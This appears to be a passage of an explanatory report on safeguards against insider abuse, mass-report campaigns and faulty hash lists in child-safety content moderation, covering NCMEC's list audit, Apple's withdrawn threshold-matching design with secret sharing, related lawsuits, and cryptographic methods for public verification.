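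A platform can also require two people to approve dangerous actions, such as transferring an account or adding a hash. This is probably more useful against insiders than against phone scams. Suppose one employee in 20 falls for a scam call. An attacker who needs one login makes 20 calls on average, and one who needs two makes 40, although more calls make it more likely that somebody raises the alarm. A corrupt employee can't keep asking colleagues to help, because each one might report them.

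Alzabarah allegedly only looked at data, and requiring a second person to approve every lookup would make ordinary work very slow. Logging lookups would help more. If support staff usually open 50 accounts a day, the company can investigate someone who opens 500, or who opens accounts unrelated to any complaint.

The log has to be tamper-evident, because an insider with enough access might edit it. One way to do this is to calculate a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

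*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

*H* is an ordinary file hash, so if someone alters entry 500, the fingerprints of that entry and all later ones will no longer match. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside, such as an auditor. The auditor can't read the log from the fingerprint, but can later show if the company changed the log. The log doesn't prevent misuse, and it helps only if somebody checks it.

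Limits on report floods should make it useless to file the same complaint many times. If 500 people each file 40 reports about the same 25 posts, and every report becomes a separate task, reviewers receive 20,000 tasks and genuine complaints about other posts have to wait. Grouping reports by post reduces the 20,000 tasks to 25. The platform doesn't need to work out which reporters are honest, and a legitimate wave of complaints still leads to a review. The platform should probably also hide the number of reports from reviewers, who might otherwise take 800 complaints as evidence that a post breaks a rule.

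Grouping doesn't help against a campaign that spreads its reports over thousands of a target's posts. In that case, the platform could limit the number of review tasks about one account and have a reviewer look at a sample first. It could also give less weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were mostly wrong.

If a platform retrains its classifier on appeal outcomes, attackers could also use appeals to poison the training data. The platform could keep appeal decisions out of automatic retraining until someone outside the appeals team has checked a sample. Excluding them permanently would be a mistake, because successful appeals are among the best examples of innocent content that the classifier wrongly flags.

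### Checking lists of known material

A wrong entry on a hash list can do more damage than a wrong decision about one post, because many companies may act on the entry automatically. The organisations that maintain these lists have quite different safeguards. Rottier and colleagues interviewed staff at several of them and described five sets of rules without saying which organisation each set belonged to.

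| Organisation | Approval needed for an entry | Can reviewers see earlier votes? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Three matching votes | No |
| B | Member organisations add entries directly, and others can dispute them | Not specified |
| C | Three approvals, for severe abuse of children under 13 only | Yes, according to the study's comparison |
| D | One, two, three or more reviews, depending on the content | Sometimes |
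| E | Two reviews | Yes |

Organisation B is the most vulnerable to a dishonest member, because a bad entry stays in effect until somebody notices it. Organisation E used to require three reviews but dropped one after an internal evaluation found that it added little. A staff member at one organisation called the third review a "massive waste of time and reviewers", and all the reviewers interviewed mentioned the psychological strain of repeated exposure. But in the Dutch experiment, the third vote revealed a disagreement about roughly 8 percent of files, even though the earlier votes were visible. Requiring a third vote only for doubtful images would spare reviewers most of the extra exposure, but someone would first have to recognise which images are doubtful.

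The Dutch police reviewers disagreed most often about images from a known series. Under Dutch case law, an image that shows no abuse can count as abuse material if another image in the same series shows abuse. Reviewers who recognise the setting or logo vote for abuse, while others see a harmless picture. A hash list can therefore contain entries that look like mistakes to anyone who views them without the rest of the series.

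#### The audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, had Concentrix, a company that provides content moderators, audit its list. Between 16 October and 8 December 2023, nine moderators compared 538,922 images and videos with the federal definition of child pornography, according to Concentrix (2024). Each item received two separate reviews. The moderators found 59 items that did not meet the definition, about one in 9,100, and NCMEC removed them all in less than five working days.

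Fifty of the exceptions did not meet the definition. Another five were cartoons, two were damaged videos, and in two cases the moderators couldn't tell whether the person was a child.

The result is strong evidence that nearly the whole list was correct, but weaker evidence that only 59 entries were wrong. The moderators completed nearly 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks and spent 40 to 65 percent of their working time on them. Assuming a 40-hour week, they averaged about four to six seconds per review, even though more than half of the items were videos. Wrong entries were also extremely rare, and people tend to miss rare targets. The auditor's letter doesn't mention any innocent images planted to measure how often the moderators missed wrong entries. Even if they missed nine in ten, almost 99.9 percent of the list would have been correct.

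The audit was not fully independent. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), Concentrix won the job in a competition but then donated the $300,000 audit, and its moderators used NCMEC's review system and protocols. NCMEC also trained them on the system, although it gave no directions after the audit began. An auditor from another country with its own tools would probably be more likely to notice a mistake built into NCMEC's procedure.

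The audit also doesn't cover everything NCMEC distributes. NCMEC shares lists from other organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK, which says in *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* that it verifies its own entries and is independent of government and police. One image can have several hashes in different formats, so the 538,922 items can't be compared directly with the 12.1 million hashes NCMEC was sharing by the end of 2025.

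### Apple's withdrawn design

In 2021 Apple announced a system, which it later dropped, that combined many of these controls. Apple assumed that somebody might put an innocent picture on a child safety organisation's list, by mistake or under pressure, and designed the later steps to limit the damage.

The first safeguard was that Apple would use a hash only if at least two child safety organisations under different governments had submitted it independently. If a government forced its national organisation to add a protest photo, Apple would therefore not use the photo's hash unless an organisation in another country added the same photo.

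This protection depends on the organisations reviewing images separately. If one copies another's list without checking it, the second approval adds no protection. Two allied governments could also make the same demand. The rule would also have reduced detection. If one organisation listed 500,000 images and another listed 300,000, with 100,000 in common, Apple would have searched for only those 100,000 and discarded the other 600,000, even though nearly all of them would probably have been correct.

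Next, Apple would put the same encrypted list on every iPhone as part of the operating system. It would publish a fingerprint of the list, which users could compare with the fingerprint of the list on their phone, so Apple couldn't secretly send a special list to one dissident. An outside auditor could confirm, in a secure room at Apple, that the list contained only hashes the organisations agreed on.

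The phone would compare each photo with the list during an upload to iCloud, but the result would not be immediately readable on the phone or by Apple. Apple would receive each photo with an encrypted "voucher" containing a small copy of it. Apple could not decrypt the vouchers until the account reached the threshold of 30 matches.

The lock relies on a method called secret sharing. The phone hides the key as the starting value of a curve whose other coefficients are random:

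*f*(*x*) = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₂₉*x*²⁹

Each matching photo gives Apple one point on the curve. Thirty points are enough to reconstruct the curve and read off *f*(0), which is the key. With 29 points, every possible key still fits equally well. Photos that don't match provide no usable points, so Apple could not open their vouchers even after the account reached the threshold. Phones would also send some fake vouchers, so that Apple could not count an account's real matches before the account reached the threshold.

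Apple planned to publish the threshold for each version of the operating system, so if a government had pressured Apple into lowering it, users could at least have seen the change.

Apple's servers applied the second, secret hash after the threshold was reached. If attackers worked out how to fool this hash, Apple could replace it without changing the software on anyone's phone, according to the analysis in Educated Guesswork.

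Finally, an Apple employee would look at the small copies and report the account only if they showed child abuse. Apple did not have the images the list was made from, so the employee would judge what the pictures showed rather than whether they matched the list. This would protect people if the list wrongly included something like a protest photo, because the employee would reject it. A government that wanted to find such photos would have to force Apple to change its instructions to reviewers as well as the list. But the employee might also reject an image that counts as abuse material only because of the series it comes from.

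Each safeguard covers much of what the others miss. Apple's auditor would have checked that the list was assembled correctly without opening any pictures, while Concentrix opened NCMEC's pictures but did not check which hashes reached each company. Apple's combination never went into operation, so how well it would have worked is unknown.

#### Why Apple dropped it

In August 2023, the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, asked Apple to revive the plan. Apple (2023) replied that scanning everyone's private files would give data thieves new ways to attack and could lead to demands to search for other content, such as political or religious material. It concluded that it could not practically carry out the plan without endangering users' security and privacy.

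Apple also mentioned that other companies' scanning had caught innocent parents who shared normal pictures of their babies. That argument is weaker against Apple's own design, which would have looked only for known images, because Mark's photos were new. The worry about wider searches is more serious, because Apple's main answer in 2021 was a promise to refuse requests for them.

Apple now faces lawsuits for not scanning. West Virginia sued in February 2026, alleging that Apple filed only 267 reports with NCMEC in 2023, compared with Google's 1.47 million (Maruf, 2026, *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years*). These counts depend on how hard each company looks as well as how much abuse material it stores. The state also calls Apple's hash far inferior to PhotoDNA, so the 2021 design might not have satisfied the state either. Apple says protecting users' safety and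 privacy is central to its work, and points to a feature that warns children about nude images.

A federal court sent West Virginia's suit against Apple over child sexual abuse material (CSAM) back to state court, and Apple has given notice that it will appeal (Legal Newsline, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*). In July 2026 another federal judge dismissed a class action over abuse material in iCloud, ruling that a 1996 law shields Apple from liability (Chawake, 2026, *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*).

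### Outside scrutiny of secret systems

Outsiders need to check many of these controls, but organisations also have good reasons to keep details of their review systems secret. If an organisation published its hashes, offenders could test whether their images were listed, and attackers could create images that match the hashes. Publishing thresholds would help spammers. Outsiders usually can't inspect the listed images either, because possessing them is a crime.

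Researchers face the same obstacle. Rottier and colleagues never saw the images in their experiment, and the police checked parts of the paper for sensitive details before publication. The paper names the participating organisations but doesn't link them to their review rules, so a company can't use it to find out whether the list it relies on requires one review or three. NCMEC did not respond to the invitation to take part. Some platforms cite privacy when they withhold content from Appeals Centre Europe, which creates a similar problem for individual disputes.

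One remedy is to bring the auditor to the material, as NCMEC did at its office in Rochester, New York. The auditor sees everything and publishes only the result. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor, which is easier if someone other than the audited organization chooses and pays the auditor. A company could likewise show an auditor its thresholds and publish only the resulting error rates.

Cryptography can reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three kinds of proof for systems like Apple's. The first lets the public confirm that named outside groups have approved the list in use. If the company later switched lists, the approval would not match the new one. But cryptography can't judge the pictures themselves, so the groups still have to examine them properly before approving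 them.

The second proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing the list's contents. A newspaper could ask for such a proof about a famous war photograph, or a protest movement about its poster. This would make it riskier for a government to add well-known political images. The proof is much less useful for private photos, because somebody has to know which picture to ask about.

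The third method ensures that users eventually learn if one of their photos caused a false match. At present, an innocent person may never find out that a company or the police looked at their pictures, and so can't complain. If enough affected users came forward, the notices would also let outsiders count false matches without relying on the company's figures. Scheffler and colleagues describe the three methods as practical and compatible with existing designs, but accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it.
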